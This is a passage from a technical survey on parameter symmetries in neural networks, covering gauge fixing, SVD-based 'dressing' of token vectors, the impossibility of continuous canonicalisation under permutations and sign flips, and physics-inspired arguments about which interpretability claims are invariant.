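In 2024 van Nierop gave an early description of transformers as gauge-invariant models and proposed using gauge fixing to remove parameters. For example, we can choose d_h linearly independent columns of a head's W_Q, which form a square matrix M. Replacing W_Q by M⁻¹W_Q and W_K by MᵀW_K leaves the query–key product unchanged and turns the chosen columns into the identity matrix. For a head of width 64, this removes 4,096 parameters.

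Van Nierop estimates that 1.3 percent of the parameters are redundant in GPT-2, 0.7 percent in GPT-2 XL and 0.3 percent in LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. The LLaMA estimate ignores rotary encoding, and this encoding leaves much less freedom in the queries and keys. Counting only the changes that rotary encoding allows reduces the number of redundant dimensions from 201 million to about 118 million, or 0.2 percent of the parameters. Removing redundant parameters may also change the result of training, because training can proceed at different speeds from equivalent weight settings. Van Nierop assumes instead that flat directions add computation without helping training.

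Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applies gauge fixing to the scales of relu units. If n₁ is the length of a unit's incoming weight vector and n₂ that of its outgoing one, the sum log n₁ + log n₂ is invariant under rescaling, and the difference

v = log n₁ − log n₂

measures the imbalance. For the unit (2, 3), v is −0.41, and for the equivalent unit (20, 0.3) it is 4.20. Every orbit of a unit with nonzero weight vectors contains one balanced version, with v = 0. Terin does not move the network directly to this version but adds a penalty to the training loss, λ times the average of v² over all units.

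The penalty can change the function, although Terin describes it as acting only on redundant directions. For example, one gradient step of size 0.1 on v² alone moves the weights from (2, 3) to about (2.04, 2.97), which raises their product from 6 to 6.07. Terin's equations contain this effect, which disappears only at balance. The penalty also changes the incoming weights without changing the bias, which moves the point at which the unit switches on. As a check, Terin rescaled trained networks at random and found the same outputs to within rounding error, which confirms the symmetry but doesn't test the penalty. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by √(n₂/n₁) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor would balance a unit without changing the function, much like the balancing that Kim uses for gradient scores.

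Terin trained networks with 20 hidden units to fit a noisy curve. The validation error was 0.5156 with λ = 0.05, about the same as the 0.5169 without the penalty, and rose to 0.63 with λ = 0.5. At the highest learning rate, Terin labels training without the penalty unstable and training with λ = 0.2 stable, but the validation error was still lower without the penalty (0.521 compared with 0.568). These results give little reason to use the penalty, at least in such small networks.

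### Dressing the tokens

François and Ravera prefer dressing to symmetry breaking, because breaking a symmetry introduces directions that have no meaning of their own. Their paper, which François and Ravera published in *APS Open Science* in June 2026, collects the token vectors of a text in a matrix X with one row per token. A rotation R of the residual stream turns X into XRᵀ. They list three kinds of variables that should survive this:

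- the Gram matrix XXᵀ;
- the matrix XAXᵀ, where A is a learned matrix;
- a dressed version of X itself.

XAXᵀ is invariant only if A becomes RARᵀ when the stream rotates by R, as the query–key product does when its weights compensate for the rotation. If A stays fixed, XAXᵀ generally changes. For example, if A keeps only the first coordinate, the token (3, 0) has a score of 9 with itself. After a quarter turn the token is (0, 3), and the score is 0.

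François and Ravera also sketch, as an idealised prototype, an attention layer that uses only the Gram matrix. The score of two tokens is a learned function of their inner product and their lengths, and the output for each token is a weighted average of the token vectors. This layer commutes with rotations by construction, but it is much more limited than ordinary attention. It can't give one direction of the stream more weight than another, and its outputs always lie in the span of the token vectors.

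Dressing keeps the vectors but describes them relative to a frame that the tokens themselves provide. The frame is an orthogonal matrix u[X] that satisfies

u[XRᵀ] = u[X]Rᵀ

for every rotation or reflection R. The dressed tokens are the rows of X̂ = X u[X]⁻¹. After a rotation they become XRᵀ(u[X]Rᵀ)⁻¹ = XRᵀR u[X]⁻¹, which is X̂ again.

François and Ravera construct the frame from the singular value decomposition X = PΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. The first points in the direction along which the tokens' squared coordinates have the largest sum, the second points in the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The singular values in Σ are the square roots of these sums. Setting u[X] = Vᵀ gives X̂ = XV, so each token's new coordinates are its inner products with the columns of V.

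For the tokens (3, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 3 and 1, and the columns of V can be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the dressed tokens equal the original ones. After the quarter turn, the tokens are (0, 3) and (−1, 0), and the columns can be (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The inner products of the tokens with these columns again give the dressed tokens (3, 0) and (0, 1).

### When the frame is not unique

The decomposition does not determine the signs of the columns. If we choose (1, 0) instead of (−1, 0) after the quarter turn, the dressed tokens are (3, 0) and (0, −1). Each of the two columns can take either sign, so there are four possible versions of the dressed tokens.

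François and Ravera suggest choosing the signs by a deterministic rule. The rule has to refer to the tokens instead of the original coordinates. For example, it can make the first nonzero token coordinate along each axis positive. Making the largest entry of each column positive doesn't work, because the second column is then (0, 1) before the quarter turn and (1, 0) after it, and the second token's dressed coordinate changes from 1 to −1.

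Equal singular values leave more freedom in choosing V. For the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and any two perpendicular unit vectors can serve as the columns of V. François and Ravera acknowledge this and propose either avoiding such cases or accepting that the dressed tokens have several versions.

Near such a point, the frame can jump. If the tokens are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), the first axis points along the first token. If they are (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), the first axis points at 45 degrees. The first token's dressed coordinates are then about (0.71, 0.70) instead of (1.01, 0), although its vector has hardly changed. No choice of signs or order of the axes removes this jump.

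Part of the frame is also undetermined when a text has fewer tokens than the stream has dimensions. With 100 tokens in a stream of width 768, at least 668 directions have a singular value of zero. The choice of these directions doesn't affect the dressed tokens, whose coordinates along them are zero, but it does affect other vectors that we express in the same frame, such as the reading weights of hidden units.

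For interpretability, a more serious problem is that the frame depends on the text. In a text with the tokens (3, 0) and (0, 1), the original direction (1, 0) is the first axis. In a text with the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 3), it is the second. So if the first dressed coordinate stands for a concept in one text, a researcher can't assume that it does in another. Adding a token can also change the frame. If (0, 4) follows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the second direction becomes the larger one, and the first token's dressed coordinates change from (3, 0) to (0, 3). A language model that computed with these coordinates would pass information from later tokens to earlier ones.

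We can solve this problem with a fixed set of reference inputs. We run the network on chosen texts and collect d linearly independent vectors from one layer as the rows of a square matrix Y. We then write Y = SQ, where S = (YYᵀ)^(1/2) and Q is orthogonal. Rotating the stream leaves S unchanged and turns Q into QRᵀ, so Q satisfies the dressing equation. The coordinates Qx of any vector x are therefore the same in every rotated version of the network, and they refer to the same axes in every text.

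This frame also has no free signs, and it changes smoothly as long as the reference vectors stay independent. The sign flips and jumps therefore come from the singular value decomposition rather than from dressing. But the axes still depend on which references we choose, so they are useful for comparing vectors but not for finding directions that matter to the network.

### Training without redundant directions

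François and Ravera also want to prevent training from moving the weights along their orbits. One proposal is to remove the part of each update that points along the orbit. This changes nothing for ordinary gradient descent because, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out, the gradient of the loss is already perpendicular to the orbit. For the unit (2, 3), the orbit runs in the direction (2, −3) and the gradient is proportional to (3, 2), so their inner product is 0.

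The projection changes Adam's steps. For example, removing the component along (2, −3) from a step proportional to (1, 1) leaves a step proportional to about (1.15, 0.77). But projection doesn't make training independent of the starting version. Gradient descent needs no projection, yet differently scaled versions of a unit still learn at different speeds. François and Ravera acknowledge that the result depends on how we measure angles between weight changes, and that no choice is canonical.

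Another proposal is to train the products themselves, such as W_O W_V. This removes the dependence on the starting version, but the product must keep a rank of at most d_h. François and Ravera describe two ways to ensure this:

- Write the product as AB, where A has d_h columns and B has d_h rows. But A and B are then just W_O and W_V under other names, with the same redundancy and the same gradients.
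- Update the whole product, then keep only its d_h largest singular values. This does differ from ordinary training, but for d = 768 and d_h = 64 it means storing six times as many numbers and computing a decomposition after each step.

Dividing out the symmetry doesn't by itself remove the conserved quantities that can slow down training with momentum, although they argue that it does. For example, we can ignore a planet's angle around the sun and describe only its distance, but its angular momentum still appears in the equation for the distance unless it is zero. Similarly, if weights begin training with some rotation along their symmetry orbit, that rotation would still affect them in the reduced description.

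Their restriction of the query–key symmetry to rotations also matters here, because in a head of width 64, projecting out only the rotations would leave 2,080 of the 4,096 redundant dimensions. Training the query–key product avoids this error. Van Nierop and Hashimoto et al. had both already given the full symmetry in 2024.

François and Ravera report no experiments and do not claim that their methods improve speed, memory use or accuracy. They propose comparing a standard transformer with a Gram-based version and a version trained without redundant directions, on the same task and with similar numbers of parameters. They also suggest using 20 to 50 random seeds to measure how much the results depend on the initial weights.

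## What carries over to permutations and sign flips

Reordering hidden units or attention heads, or flipping the signs of tanh units, changes the weights in discrete steps. For example, a layer of three units with different weights has only six possible orderings. Most methods for continuous symmetries rely on small changes, so we have to check which still apply.

### What a discrete group lacks

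All six versions have the same loss, but the loss usually changes along a path from one to another, so reordering alone creates no flat directions. Zhao and colleagues note that discrete symmetries replicate minima instead of connecting them. A discrete symmetry gives gradient flow no conserved quantity, and an optimiser's step has no component along the orbit to project out.

François and Ravera conclude that reordering attention heads only relabels them, and they call this a "residual reference-frame freedom". They are right about the reorderings themselves. But if a layer has a spare head, flat paths can connect the reordered versions. Suppose head 3 has W_O = 0, so it writes nothing to the residual stream. We can then swap heads 1 and 2 without ever changing the output:

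1. Change head 3's query, key and value weights to those of head 1. The output stays the same because head 3 still writes nothing.
2. Gradually reduce head 1's W_O to zero while raising head 3's W_O to head 1's old value. Both heads have the same attention pattern and values, so the sum of their outputs doesn't change.
3. Head 1 is now spare. Move head 2 into its place in the same way, then move head 3 into the place of head 2.

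We saw the same with redundant tanh units. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that one extra unit per layer is enough to connect all reordered copies of a minimal tanh network.

Permutations cause less trouble than rotations when a network is trained with Adam. As we saw, reordering the coordinates reorders Adam's steps in the same way, but rotating them doesn't rotate the steps to match. Reordering a network's units before training therefore only reorders the units of the trained network, apart from rounding errors.

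### No continuous rule can choose a sign or an order

Gauge fixing can remove reorderings and sign flips by choosing one version of each network, but the rules for choosing it are not continuous in general.

Signs are the simplest case. In two or more dimensions, no continuous rule can pick one vector from every pair v and −v with v nonzero. To see why, suppose such a rule exists, and let s(v) be 1 if it picks v and −1 if it picks −v. The rule must pick the same vector whether we start from v or −v, so s(−v) = −s(v). Since the picked vector s(v)v changes continuously with v, so does s(v). But we can move v continuously to −v without passing through zero, and s can't change along this path because its only values are 1 and −1. So s(−v) = s(v), which is a contradiction.

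In one dimension, every continuous path from 3 to −3 passes through zero, so the rule "make the number positive" is continuous away from zero. A network's output stays the same when the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of a tanh unit all change sign. If the unit has a single outgoing weight, we can choose the signs that make that weight positive, and this rule is continuous as long as the unit contributes to the output. But with at least two incoming and two outgoing weights, both weight vectors can move continuously to their negatives without passing through zero, so no continuous rule exists. The same is true of choosing the signs of the axes in dressing by singular value decomposition.

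A similar argument shows that no continuous rule can number the units if each has two or more weights. We describe each unit by a vector of all its weights and assume that no two units are equal. A numbering rule rearranges a list of units, and it must give the same result for every initial order. If the result changes continuously as the units move, the rule has to apply the same rearrangement along the whole path, because changing it would make some entry jump from one unit to another. In two or more dimensions, two units can exchange places without ever becoming equal. The rule therefore applies the same rearrangement to the original list and to the list with those two units exchanged. This gives two different results for the same set of units, which contradicts the requirement that the initial order not matter.

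*FSPool* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) proves this with two opposite points on a circle. After half a turn, the set of points is the same as before, but each point is where the other one was. A list that depends only on the set must return to its starting state, so at some angle its two entries have to swap abruptly. The paper also reports such jumps in a network trained to output a set of four points as a list. *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2023) shows that any such rule has uncountably many discontinuities.

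Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove a more general result. They use "canonicalisation" to mean picking one representative from each orbit. They also consider frames, which pick several group elements for each input and average a function over the resulting versions of that input. For permutations of points in two or more dimensions, a frame must use all n! orders to guarantee that averaging a continuous function gives a continuous function, even if we only require continuity where all the points are distinct. They state this for sets of points in space, but it also applies to a layer if we treat each unit's weights as a point.

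### What a jump looks like

Suppose a layer has two GELU units with incoming weights (1.00, 0) and (0, 1.01), and we number them by the length of their incoming weight vector, shortest first. A small training step changes the first unit's weights to (1.02, 0). The function hardly changes, but the units swap numbers, so the weights of "unit 1" change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.01). If the first unit responds to dogs and the second to cats, a researcher who relies on this numbering will report that unit 1 has switched from dogs to cats.

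Within one training run, we can avoid this by identifying each unit by its position in memory, which does not change during training. But this numbering depends on the path training took. If the two points on the circle keep their labels during the half-turn, the set is the same afterwards but the labels are swapped. This is another reason we can't use positions to match units across separate runs.

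### Gribov's problem

Gauge fixing can fail for continuous groups too. In theories of the nuclear forces, physicists often choose potentials that satisfy the Landau condition, which sets a certain sum of their derivatives to zero. Vladimir Gribov found in 1978 that several potentials on the same orbit can satisfy it. Maas (2010), in *On gauge fixing*, explains that these Gribov copies are equivalent descriptions, but no small transformation leads from one to another, so a condition based only on small changes can't separate them. Singular value decompositions that differ only by sign flips are similar, since they also all satisfy the rule meant to pick one.

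Isadore Singer showed that the problem also arises with conditions other than Landau's. According to *Quantization of Yang-Mills Theories without the Gribov Ambiguity* (2016), he found that no continuous gauge fixing avoids the copies if the theory is defined on a three- or four-dimensional sphere and its group is compact and non-Abelian (meaning that the order of transformations matters). The same paper claims an exception for a space with three circular directions.

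Both failures come from the shape of the space of descriptions, but they occur under different conditions. According to *Brout-Englert-Higgs physics* (2017), Gribov's problem doesn't occur in Abelian theories, where the order of transformations makes no difference. The order of sign flips makes no difference either, but we saw that no continuous rule can choose the signs.

Physicists have found ways to work with the copies. Maas describes one method that picks a copy at random and another that looks for the copy that minimizes a certain quantity. Finding that copy is an NP-hard problem. *A window on infrared QCD with small expansion parameters* (2021) describes a third method, which sums over all the copies with unequal weights. Maas also notes that physicists can calculate observable quantities without fixing a gauge.

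### Describing units without numbering them

We can describe a layer without numbering its units, because the quotient still exists and many invariant quantities change continuously. For a sign flip, v and −v have the same matrix vvᵀ, which determines v up to its sign. For reorderings, we can use any symmetric function, such as a sum over all units or the largest value in the layer. Sorting the values of a single quantity, such as the lengths of the incoming weight vectors, is also continuous. In the example with dogs and cats, the sorted lengths change only from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.02).

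Sorting several quantities separately can lose information, however. Suppose one layer has two ReLU units with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 3) and (2, 4), and another has two with (1, 4) and (2, 3). Both layers have sorted incoming weights 1 and 2 and sorted outgoing weights 3 and 4. But for positive x, the first layer outputs 3x + 8x = 11x and the second outputs 4x + 6x = 10x. The sum over units of incoming weight times outgoing weight is also a symmetric function, and it distinguishes the two layers.

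Interpretability researchers usually want to talk about particular units. Reordering the units doesn't change whether statements such as "there is a unit that responds to dogs but not to cats" or "exactly three units respond to dogs" are true. These statements still need careful testing, because if we search 3,072 units using a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate, we should expect about 31 to pass by chance. We should therefore find the unit on one set of inputs and test it on another.

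We can also identify a unit by its connections. A first-layer unit takes inputs with a fixed meaning, such as the pixels of an image, so we can describe it by its weights on those inputs. We can then describe a second-layer unit by what it reads from the first-layer units. Researchers already do this with induction heads. The name refers to what the head does with the output of an earlier head, so it still applies if we reorder the heads.

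A description that picks out a single unit can't be continuous everywhere, for the same reason that a numbering can't. But we can measure how far the units can move before it might pick a different one. Suppose we define a unit as the one whose weight vector is closest to a reference vector r. If its distance from r is 0.2 and the next unit's distance is 1.5, the description will pick the same unit as long as every unit moves by less than half the difference, or 0.65. The same method works with activations on a fixed set of reference inputs. For relu units, we first have to remove the scale, for example by dividing each unit's vector of activations by its norm.

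### Averaging over orders

If a calculation depends on the order of the units, we can make it invariant by repeating it for every order and averaging the results. But the average may no longer measure what we wanted. For example, averaging the incoming weight of unit 1 over all orders gives the average incoming weight of the whole layer. Similarly, if a sign flip turns v into −v, averaging over both signs gives zero for every v.

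Averaging a network's predictions makes more sense, but the number of orders grows too quickly to include them all. Dym and colleagues therefore use weighted frames, which average over a few orders with unequal weights. They project the points onto several fixed directions, sort them along each one, and weight each order by the smallest gap between neighbouring points. As two points get closer to swapping places along a direction, the gap shrinks to zero, so that direction's order has no weight when it changes.

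For example, two units described by (1.00, 0.3) and (1.01, 2.3) have gaps of 0.01 and 2 along the two coordinate axes. The order along the first axis therefore has a weight of only 0.5 percent. If the first unit's first coordinate rises to 1.02, this order reverses, but the weighted average changes smoothly.

With n distinct points in d dimensions, (n − 1)d directions are enough. The paper's theorem gives n(d − 1), but this is too few for three points in a plane, because we can draw a triangle with one side perpendicular to each of the three directions. For a hidden layer of the smallest GPT-2, with 3,072 units and 1,537 weights and biases per unit, (n − 1)d is about 4.7 million directions. This is far fewer than the 3,072! permutations of the units, but still requires a lot of computation.

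Dym and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. They turned each image into 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognise the digit. Some methods averaged over one or more randomly chosen orders at test time.

| Treatment of the order | Accuracy with 1 sample | Accuracy with 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | no sampling |
| Sort by horizontal position | 85.6% | no sampling |
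| Weighted orders from fixed directions | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Weighted orders from random directions | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Completely random orders | 21.0% | 22.6% |

Completely random orders hardly helped, since 25 samples are a tiny fraction of the 100! possible orders. Weighted orders did about 3 percentage points better than plain sorting, but only when the network averaged over enough samples. Dym and colleagues attribute this gain to continuity, but the weighted methods also show the network many orders of the same digit during training, which could help by itself.

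### Random permutations inside a transformer

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) use random permutations to make a network's weights easier to read. They study in-context classification, in which a transformer must predict the label of one example from labelled examples in the same input, without any change to its weights. Their inputs contain 64 labelled examples, each with seven features and one of three labels. Renaming the features or the labels doesn't change the task, but the weights of an ordinary trained transformer show little visible structure.

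In a second version of the model, Lutz and colleagues shuffle the feature coordinates and the label coordinates separately before each attention block and undo the shuffles afterwards. They draw new shuffles for every block each time the model runs, so each block has to work with the coordinates in any order. A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it.

A matrix that stays the same however its coordinates are reordered must have equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries. Averaging a matrix over all orders of its coordinates produces such a matrix. For example, swapping the two coordinates of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, 7) gives rows (7, 4) and (2, 1), and the average of the two matrices has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4).

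In the trained model, each 10 × 10 matrix was close to a form with only two free numbers, one for the features and one for the labels. This allowed Lutz and colleagues to write each layer as a short formula. If the rows of X contain the features of the labelled examples and the rows of Y their labels, with the average over classes subtracted where Y is used on the right, then

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ), X → X + α′AX, Y → Y + γ′AY.

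Each example attends most to examples with similar features and labels, and adds a weighted average of their features and labels to its own. The unlabelled example attends to the labelled ones in the same way and gradually collects evidence for a class.

The shuffled and ordinary models behaved very similarly. Averaged over five training runs, the probabilities they gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 (1 would be perfect agreement). The models' responses to small changes in the unlabelled example had a rank correlation above 0.95, and their responses to changes in the labelled examples had a correlation of about 0.8. The short formula matched the ordinary model's outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

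Lutz and colleagues conclude that the shuffling preserves the learned algorithm. But these tests compare only the models' outputs or how the outputs respond to the inputs. Networks can compute the same function in different ways, so the tests support the formula better as a description of the function than of the ordinary model's internal steps. The experiments also used only synthetic tasks and models with one head per layer, no hidden units and no normalisation.

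This method would not reveal anything about hidden units. Elementwise nonlinearities commute with reordering, so putting the units in a random order before the nonlinearity and restoring the original order afterward has no effect.

### Discrete symmetries in physics

Physicists have long worked with discrete symmetries such as permutations and sign flips. For example, a formula for two electrons may list their positions as x₁ and x₂, but exchanging the electrons only flips the sign of the wave function, which doesn't affect any measurement. Physicists often drop the labels and record how many electrons are in each state instead. They can still talk about "the electron in the left-hand trap" without saying whether it is electron 1 or 2, much as we can talk about "the unit that responds to dogs".

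Lattice gauge theories are a closer parallel to tanh networks. They replace space with a grid of points joined by links. In the simplest of them, each link has the value 1 or −1, and a gauge transformation flips the signs of all links that meet at one point. This doesn't change the product of the links around a closed loop, because a flip at any point on the loop changes the signs of two of its links.

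Flipping a tanh unit likewise changes the sign of every weight attached to it. Suppose units 1 and 2 feed into units 3 and 4. The weights from unit 1 to units 3 and 4 are 2 and 3, and those from unit 2 are −1 and 5. These four connections form a loop, and the product of their weights is −30. Flipping unit 1 changes the 2 and 3 to −2 and −3, which leaves the product at −30.

In some lattice gauge theories, physicists can average over all the values of a finite grid without fixing a gauge, because each link has only two possible values. Invariants and averaging therefore carry over to finite groups such as permutations and sign flips. Methods that need a direction along the orbit don't, because finite groups have no infinitesimal transformations.

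### Renaming units and mixing them

The most important difference for interpretability is that a permutation only relabels units, while a rotation mixes them. Suppose two units have activations (1, 0) for a picture of a dog and (0, 1) for a picture of a cat. Swapping the units gives (0, 1) for the dog and (1, 0) for the cat, so each unit still responds to only one animal. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees instead gives about (0.71, 0.71) for the dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for the cat. Both coordinates are now nonzero for both animals, and neither matches either original unit.

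Sign flips preserve some claims about a unit but not others. If a tanh unit has activation 0.9 for dogs and −0.9 for cats, a flip swaps the two values. It is still the same unit and still separates the two animals, but dogs now activate it negatively. Claims about a tanh unit should therefore be about which inputs it separates, or about the sign of its activation relative to something that flips with it, such as its outgoing weights.

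A transformer contains both kinds of parts. Reordering the heads keeps each head intact, so "there is a head that attends to the previous token" is an invariant statement. A similar statement about a single coordinate inside a head or in the residual stream usually isn't invariant. François and Ravera are right that permutations only relabel, but this is also why interpretive claims can be about individual units and heads.

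### Units that are exact copies

A unit's connections don't identify it if another unit has exactly the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Suppose we split the relu unit (2, 3) into two equal units, (2, 1.5) and (2, 1.5). Swapping them leaves every weight in the network unchanged. A relational description ignores the units' labels, so if it fits one of them, it must also fit the other.

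We can still say that there are two such units and that each contributes 3x for positive x. Removing either one reduces the slope from 6 to 3. We can tell which one we removed by its location in the computer's memory, but not from the structure of the network. Dym and colleagues use a similar observation to keep their frames small. Swapping two equal points doesn't change the input, so it can't change a function's output, and we can choose either order.

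Two units are copies only if both their incoming and outgoing weights match. If we split (2, 3) into (2, 1) and (2, 2), the two units have the same activation on every input, so no test based on activations can separate them. But they aren't copies, because their outgoing weights differ. With relu units, we also have to allow for rescaling. The units (1, 3) and (2, 1.5) count as copies under the full symmetry group because rescaling turns one into the other.

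Exact copies also show that a discrete symmetry can restrict training without a conserved quantity. Two identical units receive identical gradients, so gradient descent and Adam keep them identical. Random initial weights normally prevent units from starting out identical, but training may still push them towards each other. Zhao and colleagues report a 2024 result by Ziyin that symmetries such as permutations favour solutions that satisfy special constraints when weight decay or gradient noise is strong. For a swap of two units, the constraint is that the units are equal. Weight decay can have this effect because it penalises squared weights. If two units have the same incoming weights and their outgoing weights must add up to 3, the squares of the outgoing weights add up to 5 when the weights are 1 and 2, but to 4.5 when both are 1.5.

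Near-copies of a unit are probably more common in practice than exact copies. We can tell them apart only by small differences in their connections, which a little more training could reverse. So it is safer to describe the group by its number of units and their total contribution than to give each unit a separate role.

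## Whether interpretive claims should be restricted to invariant quantities

An interpretation based on a coordinate-dependent number may describe the stored weights instead of the network. One way to avoid this mistake is to allow interpretive claims about invariant quantities only. The argument for this rule is:

1. An interpretive claim should describe how a network computes, not how its weights happen to be written.
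2. All weight settings on one orbit are the same network, written in different ways.
3. A claim about the network is therefore true of every setting on the orbit or false of every setting.
4. A coordinate-dependent quantity has different values on the orbit.
5. Interpretive claims should therefore mention only invariant quantities.

The first premise is about what the researcher wants to know, so someone who studies weight files for another reason can reject it. The second is more controversial, because it treats networks with different weights as the same network. The last step has a gap, since a claim can mention a quantity that changes along the orbit and still be true everywhere on it. Philosophers of physics have debated both problems, because a very similar argument arises for physical theories.

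### Redundant quantities in physics

If we add the same velocity to every particle in the universe, absolute velocities change, but Newton's laws still hold and the distances and relative velocities between particles stay the same. According to the Invariance Principle, only quantities that a theory's symmetries leave unchanged are physically real, so absolute velocity is not. Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, counts Paul Dirac and Hermann Weyl among the principle's supporters.

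Potentials are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the ways of reading them into three camps:

- On a *significant* reading, a potential describes a real feature of the world, and a theory without it would lose something important.
- On a *surplus* reading, the potential is part of the theory's content, but an unnecessary part.
- On a *scaffolding* reading, the potential is no more part of the content than the letters we choose for variables. It only helps us to state the theory.

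We can read W_Q and W_K in the same three ways. Anyone who considers them scaffolding should be able to describe the head's scores without them. The query–key product makes this possible, just as Heaviside and Hertz's equations made it possible to describe electromagnetism without potentials.

The Aharonov–Bohm effect later challenged the reading of the potential as scaffolding, because the fields outside the coil don't determine the interference pattern. The most popular repair describes the potential by a number for each closed loop, but then the numbers for the parts of a region don't determine the numbers for the whole region. Suppose two overlapping arcs form a ring around the coil. A loop that stays within one arc never encloses the coil, so its number is the same whatever the current. Only a loop around the whole ring has a number that depends on the current.

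The signs of tanh weights behave similarly. In the loop of four weights whose product is −30, we can give any three of the weights whatever signs we like by flipping units. No single weight has a meaningful sign, but the number of negative weights in the loop is always odd.

Taking a potential literally can also lead to strange conclusions. Maxwell argued that the vector potential satisfies what physicists now call the Coulomb condition. The electrostatic potential at any moment then depends on where all the charges in the universe are at that moment, as if their influence travelled instantly. George FitzGerald proposed a different condition, under which waves in the potential travel at the speed of light. On the standard analysis, experiments cannot distinguish the two conditions, so the apparent instant influence comes only from the choice of description.

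### Whether symmetry is enough

Møller-Nielsen distinguishes two views of what we can conclude from a symmetry. On the *interpretational* view, we may treat models related by the symmetry as representing the same state of the world, even if we can't yet say what they have in common. On the *motivational* view, which Møller-Nielsen defends, the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for an account of what they share. Until we find one, we have to treat the models as representing different states that no observation can distinguish.

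Sometimes the account is easy to find. If we move all matter in the universe three metres to the left, the pattern of relations stays the same and only the points that occupy each place in it change. We can say, without a new theory, that a point is nothing more than its place in the pattern. But two potentials that differ by a gauge transformation assign different patterns of values to space. Here Møller-Nielsen requires a reformulation, such as the equations that contain only the fields.

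Reordering a network's units gives the same pattern under different labels. Other parameter symmetries change the weights themselves, so we need to say what stays the same. For example, the units (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) share the product 6 and the sign of the incoming weight. If we know only that two networks' outputs agree, then on the motivational view we have a reason to look for something else they share, but we can't yet call them the same network.

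Jacobs (2022), in *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, separates two versions of this demand. The weaker version requires an interpretation that describes what the models have in common. The stricter version also requires a formalism whose mathematical structures describe this common content. March, in *What is the value in an intrinsic formalism?*, argues that such a formalism has a practical advantage, because we can tell whether an expression is meaningful just by checking that it is well defined. If we instead describe the common content as a class of interchangeable versions, we have to test every expression separately.

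‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ is unchanged when W_Q is multiplied by c and W_K is divided by c, but it can change under other rescalings that preserve the query–key product. If both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, the expression equals 2. Multiplying the first query coordinate by 10 and dividing the first key coordinate by 10 raises it to 10.1. A researcher who works with the query–key product from the start can't write this expression, because it requires the two matrices separately.

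One common argument for the Invariance Principle does not carry over to networks. In *Invariance or equivalence*, Jacobs (2021) explains Dasgupta's argument that we cannot detect quantities that vary under symmetries, and that, all else being equal, we should leave undetectable things out of our theories. But anyone can open a network's weight file and see that a weight is 2 and not 20. The case for ignoring the difference therefore depends on the premise that it isn't what the researcher asked about.

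### Same function, different methods

Two programs can compute the same function by different methods. To multiply 12 by 15, one program may add fifteen 12s, while another adds 12 × 10 and 12 × 5. Interpretability researchers want to know which method a network uses, so a rule that treats all programs with the same outputs as equivalent would be too coarse.

The second premise is about orbits, so it does not imply this. Suppose a symmetry changes the activations of one layer from h to Dh. The matrix D is the same for every input, so each intermediate state of one version corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and both versions go through corresponding states in the same order. The two multiplication programs have no such correspondence, since the first passes through 12, 24, 36 and so on, while the second computes only 120 and 60.

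The reply is weaker if D can be any invertible matrix, because such a matrix can move part of the computation from one layer to the other. Suppose the first of two linear layers rotates its input by 30 degrees and the second rotates the result by another 60. A change of the hidden coordinates can turn this into a first layer that leaves its input unchanged and a second that rotates it by 90 degrees. The hidden states of the two versions still correspond, but the claim that the first layer does a third of the rotation is true only of the original. This can't happen in a ReLU layer, because the symmetries only reorder and rescale the units.

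The objection holds for equivalences outside the group. Splitting one unit's work between two may count as a different method, and equal outputs can't settle whether it does. *Architecture Before the Formula* defines one category for processes, which retain their intermediate steps, and another for the functions they compute. Different processes can correspond to the same function.

### Claims that carry their own rule of change

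A direction in the residual stream rotates when the stream does, so it is covariant rather than invariant. Researchers can still steer a model with such a direction, so a rule that forbids them to mention it would be too strict. The last step of the argument for that rule therefore has a gap.

Jacobs finds the same gap in physics. Suppose particles A and B are at positions 1 and 2 in one model and at 2 and 3 in another, and both models describe the same state of the world. Then the value 2 stands for B's location in the first model and A's in the second. We can conclude that locations are not real only if we also assume that a value always stands for the same thing, which Jacobs calls the Value-Magnitude Link. Without that assumption, we can treat the models as equivalent and still believe in locations. Similarly, if we swap unit 1 of a network with another unit, "unit 1" stands for different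 units before and after the swap.

The position that rejects this link is called *sophistication*. It requires whole statements to be invariant, but not the quantities they mention. A standard example is "total momentum is conserved". Adding the same velocity to everything changes the total momentum, but the statement remains true.

Jacobs makes this precise by asking whether we check a statement against all the equivalent models part by part or as a whole. In the two-unit network, "unit 1 is active for positive x" is true before the swap and false after it, and the reverse holds for unit 2, so neither statement has a truth value that holds for both versions. "Unit 1 or unit 2 is active for positive x" has no truth value either if we check each part first and then combine the results, but it is true in both versions if we check the whole sentence in each.

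The last step should therefore be that the truth of an interpretive claim must not change along the orbit, whatever quantities the claim mentions. The claim "Adding this list of 4,096 numbers to the stream makes the model more polite" fails this test unless it specifies the exact weights the list belongs to. "Adding the average activation on polite texts minus the average on rude texts makes the model more polite" passes because the same calculation in a rotated model gives the rotated direction.

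We can keep a quantity without keeping all the structure we usually attribute to it. *Symmetries as a Guide to the Structure of Physical Quantities* (Jacobs, 2021) attributes the problems with symmetric models to assuming too much structure in the quantities that vary. For instance, the ratios between masses are meaningful, but saying that one mass is 5 in itself adds nothing. A network's activation vectors also have less structure than lists of numbers, and how much structure they have depends on where they occur in the network. The table assumes gains of 1.

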